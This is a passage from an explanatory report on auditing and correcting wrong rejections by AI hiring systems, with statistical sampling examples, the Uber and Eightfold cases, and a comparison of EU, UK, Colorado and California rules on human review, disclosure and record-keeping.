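The earlier example had 750 rejected applicants, of whom 50 were qualified. If an auditor picks one file at random, she has a 700 in 750, or 14 in 15, chance of missing them. The chance that n random files include at least one false rejection is about:

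1 − (14/15)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at n = 44. The formula assumes she could pick the same file twice. Since she won't, 43 files are enough. At a few minutes per file, she could do this in an afternoon.

She also has to recognise false rejections. If she notices only half of them, she has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one in each file, and she needs about 89 files. She will probably do better if she can't see the score, because a score can strongly sway a reader. The employer can also mix in some files that the system advanced, so that she doesn't assume every file is weak.

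One false rejection shows that the system makes such errors, but she needs a larger sample to estimate how many. If she reads 200 of the 750 files and finds 13 qualified people, the best estimate is 13/200 × 750 ≈ 49 false rejections, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 71. The shortlist contained 150 qualified people, so the system's recall is probably between 68% (150/221) and 85% (150/177).

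She can also make the opposite mistake and call an unqualified applicant qualified. About 187 of her 200 files are correct rejections. If she misjudges 5% of those, she will wrongly count about nine of them as errors, in addition to the 13 real ones. A second person should therefore read every file she flags, again without seeing the score.

Random samples can easily miss rare faults. If the parser ruined only 10 of the 750 applications, she would need to read nearly 200 random files for a 95% chance of finding one of them. She could find such faults more efficiently by adding a separate sample of files where errors are likely, such as those with empty fields, unusual layouts or scores just below the cutoff. That sample would overstate the overall error rate, because it would contain far more errors than a random one.

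Auditors can sample rejected applicants' files only if those files still exist. Barcelona Activa had no list of the people its searches left out, so nobody could have drawn a sample from them. If the files exist and a random sample includes a garbled two-column CV, the auditor should stop sampling at random and pull every two-column CV processed by the same version of the parser.

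## Correcting a wrong decision and the fault behind it

The employer may have wrongly rejected the people whose two-column CVs the auditor pulled, and the parser is still dropping lines from new ones. Individual correction means changing a wrong decision about one person, or the data behind it. System correction means changing the model, prompt, threshold, rule or procedure that caused the error, and finding the other people it affected. An employer can easily help one person and leave the fault in place. If a recruiter types "SQL" into the software engineer's record and invites him to an interview, the parser will still drop lines from the next two-column CV.

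### From a rejection to a second look

Correcting an individual decision usually depends on the applicant, who has to learn that software took part in it, get reasons specific enough to dispute, and send evidence. Someone with authority then has to review the application afresh and change the outcome, and the employer has to correct every copy of the wrong data. Suppose each of these six steps worked for 80% of the people who reached it, an invented figure that is probably too high. Only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of wrongly rejected applicants would then complete all six.

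Many applicants will never challenge a wrong decision, because a rejection by software looks like any other rejection. Since January 2026, larger employers in Ontario have had to say in job adverts whether they use AI to screen applicants. In Jim Wilson's *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?* (2026), the consultant Gleb Tsipursky points out that this disclosure doesn't tell applicants what happens when the system is wrong about them. He wants employers to explain a likely rejection and let the applicant respond before it becomes final.

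The explanation has to give the applicant something to check, such as "we found no SQL experience in your CV", which the engineer can answer in one line. "Other candidates were a better match" gives him nothing to answer. Researchers use "contestability" to mean how effectively people can dispute a decision that affects them. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed in October 2026 on draft rules in Colorado. Thornhill gives the example of an applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the employer wants twelve.

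That applicant could dispute three things. He might say that the record is wrong because he worked there for fourteen months, that the employer shouldn't have ignored his part-time work, or that four months in a demanding job taught him enough. Correcting his data through a form for updating personal details would settle only the first complaint, because the other two challenge the employer's judgement.

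Even a specific reason can be false, because a language model's stated reasons may not be what determined its output. An engineer who is told he scored low for not knowing SQL may prove that he knows it and get the same score again. The employer should check the reason before sending it, or at least run the application again after the applicant responds.

It also needs a policy on new evidence. The engineer's original CV mentioned SQL, so he is only asking the employer to read what he sent. Someone who left SQL out and adds it after the rejection is asking for a second attempt, which other applicants didn't get. An employer may want to allow both requests, but accepting new material only on appeal rewards people for appealing.

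The person who reviews an appeal shouldn't see the score or the first decision. She also needs permission to advance a candidate who scored below the cutoff, because otherwise she would have to reject him even if she agreed with his appeal.

### Uber, Ola and reviews that change nothing

An employer can appoint a reviewer and still fail to provide a real review. This was a central issue in a case that four drivers brought against Uber, which had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and told them its decision was final. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the company's procedure. Software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, but on paper people made the final decision, because two members of a risk team had to consider other facts before confirming fraud or ruling it out.

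In 2021 a lower court rejected the claim that Uber had suspended drivers without human input, according to Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the decisions about them, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, in breach of European data protection law. The fourth driver had a personal interview before being deactivated, and the court accepted that this made real human involvement plausible.

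According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but failed to show that this was much more than a symbolic act. The court did not have to establish that nobody had opened the files. It had no examples or figures for cases that the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with the driver after a temporary block.

An employer could record how often its reviewers clear people whom the software flagged, and why. If they cleared 40 of the last 500 and recorded their reasons, the employer has some evidence that the reviews matter. If they cleared nobody, the software may have been right every time, but the employer should test the reviewers before believing that. Holding an interview is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the reviewer can ignore what she hears.

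The drivers also wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions. Uber argued that disclosing this would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court ruled that this argument did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their general weighting, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had lost their work.

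On the same day, the court ruled on a similar request from UK drivers to Ola, another ride-hailing company, in a case about access to data rather than dismissals. The drivers had asked about their fraud probability scores, their earnings profiles and how Ola allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator, the court held that the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

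Winning in court didn't immediately get the Uber drivers the reasons for the decisions about them. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling in the cases of two drivers. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the union that supported them, Uber had sent only more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 total represents 146 days of delay.

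Regulators took even longer. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about automated deactivations. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over the deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. The authority found no human involvement when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Toby Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

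Six years is far too long for someone who needs the income, and a fine doesn't restore anyone's account. The fine may do more for future drivers, because a penalty this large gives a company a reason to change the procedure for everyone.

### When the post has gone

A company can at least reopen a driver's account. In a separate case in April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The order shows what a full remedy for a wrong dismissal looks like, but it is weak evidence of what drivers would win in a contested case, because it was a default judgment and Uber hadn't defended itself.

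A wrongly rejected applicant often can't get a remedy equal to what he lost. By the time the engineer proves that his CV mentioned SQL, someone else may have the job, and dismissing that person would be a second injustice. The engineer also can't show that he would have been hired. If the employer interviewed eight people for one post and he was about as good as they were, he lost roughly a one-in-eight chance of getting the job.

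The employer can still correct his file, tell him what happened, and take him straight to an interview for the next similar post. If there won't be another such post, money may be the only useful remedy, and the amount is hard to settle because nobody knows how the interview would have gone. A letter inviting him to "apply again in future" is little use if his next application goes through the same parser.

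A wrong decision is much easier to correct before the interviews. If the employer sends its reasons a week before it settles the interview list, it can add the engineer without taking anything from anyone else. Tsipursky's proposal therefore has a practical advantage over an ordinary appeal, although it slows hiring. An employer that has to fill a job in three days may have to allow less time or have people read the applications likely to be rejected.

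### The Eightfold lawsuit and the right to correct a report

When an employer uses a background report, American law already gives applicants a chance to respond before they are rejected. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that this right also covers some AI hiring tools. They sued the vendor Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reported.

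According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Eightfold combines an applicant's CV with data from the employer and outside sources, then gives a match score from 0 to 5. They say this makes the score a "consumer report", like a credit report or a background check. An employer must show an applicant such a report before using it to reject them. The company that produced it must disclose its sources on request, investigate disputed items, correct them where appropriate and notify the employer.

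Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links that contained "eightfold.ai/careers", and didn't get an interview. Her complaint doesn't identify a false entry in her report, which she says she never had the chance to see. According to the National Law Review, the legal claim doesn't require her to prove that the algorithm was biased.

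Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use, which the credit-reporting law doesn't cover, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). By then the case was in federal court in California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). On 1 October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as undecided.

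Polenberg, a business trial lawyer, takes Eightfold's side in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. He argues that a software vendor doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in the software. He adds that the software produces a score only when someone activates it, so the vendor never chooses to assess anyone.

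His questions are good, but the last argument is weak. Credit bureaus also supply reports at a lender's request, so working on request can't be what separates the two businesses. And a database doesn't rate the people in it. The plaintiffs' case looks strongest if Eightfold adds information that neither the applicant nor the employer supplied. As evidence that it does, they quote its privacy policy, which names LinkedIn and GitHub among the sources.

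The plaintiffs also rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. The bureau said that a developer could fall under the law by using data from other employers or public sources to generate scores. It rescinded the guidance in May 2025. The statute hasn't changed, but the plaintiffs can no longer cite the guidance as the bureau's current position.

If they win, applicants could correct facts more easily than scores. An applicant can show that a job title is wrong, but it is much harder to show that a match score of 2.5 is inaccurate, because the score is a prediction about something that never happened. This law would probably not cover an employer that built its own tool, because it applies to companies that supply reports to third parties.

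The case also shows why a correction has to reach every copy of the data. Kistler and Bhaumik say Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can reuse it for the same person's later applications and to evaluate other people. Even with a simpler vendor, the engineer's skill may be missing from the employer's tracking system, the vendor's profile of him and a list of candidates for future jobs. If a recruiter corrects only the tracking system, the error may return when he next applies.

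Someone also has to recalculate everything derived from the wrong data. Otherwise his record will list SQL beside a score of 42 that was calculated as if he didn't know it. The employer should keep the old entry, marked as wrong and hidden from recruiters, because an auditor will need it to understand the original rejection.

### What job seekers want, and whom appeals reach

Applicants value the chance to appeal, even when a system makes relatively few mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* reports an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems, whose features the researchers combined at random. The table shows how much each change to a system raised the probability that a participant chose it.

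| Change | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrong rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can ask a human to review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
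| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| There is an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued the appeal, the opt-out and the audit about as much when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 10%. Any change was smaller than five percentage points, the limit the researchers had set in advance for a negligible effect. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued an appeal more at the higher error rate.

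The result was less clear for human involvement. Human involvement added 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. A drop of more than five points couldn't be ruled out, but the change was not significant in a different statistical model.

They think applicants value these procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Participants were told only that an appeal was available, not how well it worked or how long it took. They may have doubted that a system with many errors would have a good appeal process. Their choices were also hypothetical, with no real job at stake.

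Participants preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens first, human decides" by only three points, even though only the first lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject. So an employer can't take applicants' approval as evidence that its human reviewers or its appeals catch mistakes. To find that out, it has to count how many wrong decisions they correct.

Appeals correct few mistakes if few people file them. In the earlier example, the system rejected 50 qualified and 700 unqualified applicants. Suppose 10% of the qualified applicants and 4% of the unqualified ones appeal. The employer gets 5 + 28 = 33 appeals, which would take five and a half hours to review at ten minutes each. Even if the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, 45 of the 50 qualified applicants stay rejected.

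People who appeal may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the 50 include 25 native speakers of the employer's language and 25 recent immigrants, and 16% of the native speakers appeal but only 4% of the immigrants do. The appeals then correct the decisions for four native speakers and one immigrant. The original errors affected both groups equally, but correcting them through appeals has created a gap between the groups.

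This is a serious reason not to rely on appeals, but they are still worth having. In the example, 15% of the people who appealed were qualified, compared with 7% of all rejected applicants, so an hour of reviewing appeals finds more mistakes than an hour of reviewing random rejections. Applicants also know things that no auditor would think to check, such as what their CV said before the parser processed it. And if the parser caused 20 of the 50 false rejections, a successful appeal by one of those 20 applicants can lead the employer to the other 19, provided someone asks why the mistake happened.

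### Finding the fault and stopping it

The cause may lie in the data, the rule or target, the model, or the reviewer. An employer can usually tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how this might work for the engineer.

| Check | Finding that would explain the rejection | What to change | Whose files to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the missing SQL line by hand and run the application again | His score now clears the cutoff | The parser or the upload form | People with the same CV layout and parser version |
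| Ask people who do the job whether they need SQL | They don't | The job requirement | People who failed on that requirement |
| Have two people assess the correct data without seeing the score | Both find him qualified, but the model still scores him low | The prompt, model or cutoff | People whom the same version scored for similar jobs |
| Compare the system's output with the final decision | The system recommended him and the reviewer rejected him | The reviewer's instructions, screen or training | Other files handled under the same instructions |

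If the system uses a language model, the employer should run each version of the application several times. The employer should also finish all the checks, since a wrong decision can have several causes. The parser dropped the engineer's SQL line, and the reviewer missed the omission because her screen didn't show the original CV. If the employer repairs only the parser, she will miss the next parsing error too.

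Meanwhile, new applications keep arriving. The safest response is to suspend the system, but somebody then has to read every application. At three minutes each, 750 applications take 37.5 hours, or about a working week. A narrower suspension may be enough once the employer knows which applications are at risk. The employer could send every two-column CV to a recruiter and let the system keep sorting the rest. If 60 of the 750 CVs have two columns, reading them takes the recruiter three hours.

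Another option is to roll back to an earlier version. This works well when an update introduced the fault and the older version is still available. It won't remove a needless degree requirement that has been there from the start. The employer also has to restore the cutoff used with the older model.

### Repairs that cause new errors

The cutoff wasn't the problem in the engineer's case, though lowering it after a complaint is tempting because anyone can do it in a minute. He scored 42, so he would still be rejected unless the new cutoff were 42 or lower. Suppose the lower cutoff also advances another 100 applicants, 20 of them qualified. Recall rises from 75% to 85%, while precision falls from 60% to 49%, because 170 of the 350 people advanced are qualified. That might be a good trade for some jobs.

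Changing a prompt to fix one complaint can also affect unrelated decisions. An employer might tell a language model to accept equivalent skills, so that an applicant who wrote "PostgreSQL" gets credit for SQL. The model may then start giving SQL credit for spreadsheet skills too. To catch such errors before release, the employer needs to run the old and new prompts on a stored set of cases with known answers.

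The employer should count the cases that get worse separately from those that improve. If a new parser correctly reads the CVs of 30 qualified applicants that the old one misread, but misreads 12 that the old one read correctly, total errors fall by 18. The employer may still want to find out what went wrong with the 12 before it switches, especially if they have something in common, such as being written in another alphabet.

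Retraining the model on reviewers' overrides to correct its mistakes assumes that the overrides are right. The earlier reviewer who overrode 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones made 260 overrides in 1,000 cases, and 170 of them were mistakes. If the vendor treats her overrides as the correct answers, 65% of the corrections used to retrain the model will be wrong.

A model can average out some errors if they are random. It can't do that with a consistent preference, such as reviewers' dislike of career breaks, because the algorithm treats it as a useful rule. The recruiter who kept "liking" candidates from Google taught his tool this kind of preference, and it eventually showed him only Google candidates.

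Even a correct override can make the model less accurate if the data behind the original decision isn't fixed. Suppose the reviewer sees SQL in the engineer's original CV and advances him, but nobody repairs the parsed fields. The training data will then contain a successful applicant with no SQL. After enough such cases, the model may learn that SQL doesn't matter for the job. It will then advance people who don't know SQL, while the parser continues to drop lines.

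If reviewers see only the shortlist, they can override the system only by rejecting candidates. A model trained on those overrides may become stricter, and the corrections won't include the 50 qualified people left off the shortlist.

Before learning from overrides, an employer should repair the underlying data and have a second person check the overrides without seeing the score. It should also add examples from the rejected applications. This produces fewer examples than a year of unchecked overrides would, but the vendor will know what they mean.

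### Reopening past cases

Once the repair works, the employer can go back to the people the fault affected. For the parser, the employer would search its decision records for every two-column CV that went through the faulty version. If nobody recorded version numbers, it has to search the whole period when the fault might have existed. If it has already deleted an applicant's CV, it can reassess them only if it still has their address and asks them to send the CV again.

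Running the repaired system on the old files sorts them quickly, but a person should read those it still rejects, because the parser fault may have hidden a second one. Reading them all is easy if there are 60, but with 6,000 the employer could start with those whose score changed and read a random sample of the rest.

Corrections should start with open vacancies, whose applicants can still get an interview. If the employer interviews the top 50 and a corrected score puts the engineer in 43rd place, somebody else drops to 51st. That person has done nothing wrong and may already have an invitation, so the simplest solution is to interview 51 people.

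Some of the affected people may have applied to other employers. If the parser belongs to the vendor, every customer with the same version has probably rejected people for the same reason, and the engineer's complaint to one employer won't reach the others. Only the vendor knows who all its customers are, so a contract should require it to tell them about a fault and give the dates and version numbers they need to search their own records.

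The employer then has to contact people who may not know that anything went wrong. A useful letter would say that the software failed to read part of their CV, that a person has now read it, and whether they can still have an interview. A general statement such as "We have updated our systems" won't mean much to someone who was rejected four months ago.

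## What the law requires of employers and vendors

Few laws require an employer to send that letter. Most legal duties concern earlier steps, such as who reviews a decision, what the vendor discloses and which records the employer keeps. The laws differ considerably, and several of the most detailed ones don't apply yet.

### What applies in December 2026

| Law | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
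| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions made without real human involvement | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff knowledge of AI | Applies since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for "high-risk" systems | Oversight, vendor information, logs | Apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about drivers, couriers and other platform workers | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law |
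| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force on this point since February 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction and review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement in doubt |
| California privacy rules | Notice, access, opt-out or appeal | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California civil-rights rules | Discrimination and records | Apply since October 2025 |

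The European Union's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it filters applications, evaluates candidates or informs promotion and dismissal decisions. The main duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late.

Under the same regulation, the high-risk duties apply to a hiring tool in use before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the model that produces the scores would probably count as a significant change. A new prompt or cutoff is harder to classify, although either can change who gets an interview.

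In Colorado, the uncertainty comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 to block an earlier state AI act. A magistrate judge stayed enforcement of that act on 27 April, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The legislature then replaced the act, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law does not require impact assessments or risk-management programmes and imposes no duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

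The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the legislature removed the anti-discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit. However, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reported on 3 December that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The stay predates the new law, so it is unclear how far it protects employers in January. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January regardless of the stay.

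### Reviewers who know enough

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required employers and vendors to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this duty to governments, which may be why accounts of the reform disagree. The European Union ultimately kept the duty on employers and vendors but weakened it. They must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what staff already know and how the system will be used. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

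An employer could therefore comply even if none of its recruiters knew that the parser garbles two-column CVs. It would have more trouble defending a general course on chatbots that didn't cover the hiring system, because the measures must take the context into account.

From December 2027, Article 26 adds a stronger duty, which requires employers to assign oversight of a hiring system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that these people can understand its limitations, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. The 2026 amendments did not change either article. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias alone may not help much.

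The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "meaningful human review" more exactly. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the three-part test of "human involvement" in California's privacy rules. The table compares both with the AI Act.

| | Colorado | California privacy rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve, change or override the decision | Can make or change the decision | Has the necessary authority |
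| Knowledge | Has training for the review, and information about the output's limitations, inputs and main factors | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has competence and training, and can understand the system's limitations |
| Other evidence | Considers relevant, available primary evidence | Analyses other relevant information | Not specified |
| Attitude to the output | Doesn't default to it | Analyses it | Can remain aware of automation bias |

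Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence would help the software engineer most, because his reviewer saw only the parsed fields and the score. The law doesn't define "primary evidence", but an uploaded CV surely counts. Anyone who opened his would have found the line about SQL.

The rule that a reviewer must not default to the system's output is harder to apply, because her override rate doesn't show whether she follows it. An employer can show which files she opened, but it would need cases with known answers to show that she was using her own judgement.

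The Platform Work Directive protects the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions from dismissal or other penalties for overriding them. Without such protection, a recruiter might have formal authority to advance a low scorer and still worry about how her manager would react.

### Proving that a person decided

These definitions also affect which decisions the laws cover. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person was really involved in the original decision. An employer may make solely automated decisions of this kind only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

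An employer therefore benefits from claiming that its human reviewers influence decisions. The Amsterdam court rejected such a claim in Uber's case because the company couldn't show what its staff had contributed. The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in 2023, in a case about the credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose match score largely determines who gets an interview.

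The UK's 2025 reform defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It allows these decisions in more situations than the GDPR does, but sets tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Employers must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The regulator found that many employers are probably making such decisions without realising it. This matters more under the reform, because those employers won't offer the safeguards.

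California's privacy rules cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, so they don't apply to an employer whose reviewer passes the three-part test. The rules also exempt smaller businesses. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply to a company if it has annual revenue of about $28 million, handles the data of 100,000 people or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such size limit.

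Colorado's law covers a system that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Nobody can observe influence directly, so the attorney general's rules presume it when a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. This is the version adopted on 19 November, as quoted by Staney, and it wasn't yet final when Staney wrote.

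In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

The evidence can show that the reviewer independently analysed substantial information other than the system's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also show that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output, but this is weak evidence because even random overrides would produce it.

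Under an October draft, a reviewer was presumed to have been influenced by a system's output if she had seen it and her decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation and would apply to a trained reviewer who had reached the same conclusion independently.

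He is right that agreement proves little. Suppose a system and a reviewer who never sees its output each get 85% of decisions right and make their mistakes independently. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75

So they agree in three quarters of cases even without any influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and only the employer has any. The adopted wording that Staney quotes bases the presumption on the manager having seen the output and no longer mentions agreement. That is a better basis, given how strongly recommendations can sway people, although it also seems to cover managers who disagreed with the score.

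If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law doesn't cover the system, and the applicant loses the right to an explanation, a correction and an appeal. The applicant may never see the employer's evidence.

### Evidence that a review works

None of these definitions requires an employer to measure how many of the system's mistakes its reviewers catch, but some of the duties reveal more than others about the quality of a review.

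| Duty | Evidence that could satisfy it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | A suitable course | Staff had a chance to learn |
| AI Act, Article 26 | A job description and training record | A qualified reviewer exists |
| AI Act, Article 14 (vendor) | Tests of the oversight features | People can oversee the system, at least in the tests |
| GDPR, real human involvement | Cases in which reviewers changed the outcome, with reasons | Reviews have some influence |
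| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Notes, time spent and other material considered | Someone really reviewed this case |
| Platform Work Directive, regular evaluation | A study of the effects of individual decisions | Whether decisions harm people |
| California, exemption for hiring tools | Evidence that the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate | How good the tool is, but not the reviewer |

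The Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring a test of results. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of decisions that automated systems made or supported, and involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must change the system or stop using it where appropriate. But a platform could complete the evaluation without testing whether its staff notice deliberately planted errors.

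California normally requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this duty doesn't apply to a tool that only assesses a candidate's ability to do the job, as long as it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a reason to validate the tool. But even a well-validated tool misjudges some applicants, and under the exemption employers don't have to offer them an appeal.

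A training record doesn't prove that reviewers find mistakes, but a regulator can check one in minutes. A catch rate is harder to assess because it depends on which errors the tester plants, and an employer could choose easy ones. A small company with five vacancies a year may also have too few cases to measure anything. These difficulties are reasons to accept simpler tests from small employers.

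### What vendors have to disclose

A reviewer can't learn the system's limitations if the vendor keeps them secret. The table compares what Article 13 of the AI Act and Colorado's law require vendors to give employers, using some of the earlier questions about what HR staff should know.

| Question | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? | Intended purpose | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones |
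| What data did the vendor use? | Information on training, validation and test data, where appropriate | Categories of training data, as far as known |
| Where does it fail? | Accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Known limitations and risks |
| How should staff use it? | How to interpret the output and oversee the system | Instructions for use, monitoring and human review |
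| What has changed? | Changes the vendor planned in advance | Notice of material updates within a reasonable time |

Colorado's law requires vendors to disclose known limitations, so a vendor that has never tested its parser on two-column CVs has no known limitation there to disclose. The AI Act is stricter because it requires vendors to test high-risk systems and state their accuracy. Neither law guarantees that a system will be as accurate for a particular employer's applicants as it was in the vendor's tests.

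The Colorado General Assembly also allowed vendors to protect trade secrets, but a vendor must tell the employer when it withholds information the employer needs for its notices to applicants. The employer then at least knows what to ask about, and can still refuse to buy the product if the vendor won't say what outcome the model predicts.

Employers that screen CVs with a general-purpose chatbot may get much less from the vendor. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an employer that turns such a product into a hiring system becomes the provider and takes on the vendor's duties. Under the amended article, the original vendor must share known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing. However, this obligation does not apply to vendors that have clearly specified that nobody may turn their product into a high-risk system.

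Colorado's disclosure duties also apply only if the vendor marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the product to influence such decisions. In both places, a company can write "not for hiring" in its terms and owe nothing to an employer that uses the product for hiring anyway, though the employer remains responsible for its own decisions.

### How long records must last

| Rule | Who keeps what | Minimum period |
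|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Employers keep the system's logs, if they control them | 6 months |
| EU AI Act | Vendors keep technical documentation | 10 years |
| Colorado | Employers and vendors keep records needed to show compliance | 3 years |
| California civil-rights rules | Employers keep applications and data from automated decisions | 4 years |
| US federal employment rules | Employers keep applications and other hiring records | 1 year |

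Six months is a short time to keep logs. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so an EU employer could delete the logs of the first rejection while the same results were still counting against the applicant elsewhere. Employers can keep logs longer, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. An employer should therefore estimate in advance how long complaints and audits take, set a retention period to match, and write down its reason.

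Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric features. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A hiring system could log neither and still have the logging features Article 12 requires. Without the parsed fields and the reviewer's name, nobody could reconstruct how the engineer was rejected.

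In Colorado, an employer's records "may include" version identifiers, logs of changes and documentation of fixes, while a vendor's must include version identifiers and changelogs. An employer that kept only the minimum might know which version rejected the engineer but not have the CV it processed. According to Crenshaw, the October draft treated final scores and rankings as personal data that applicants could request, which would be a strong practical reason to store them.

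The amended AI Act helps with the missing group data that weakened the audits in New York. It extends to employers the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The new article doesn't require anyone to look for bias. An employer that deletes the data right after correcting the bias can't repeat the same analysis a year later, so it should save the group totals first.

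### What a rejected applicant can find out

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the court or the regulator, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

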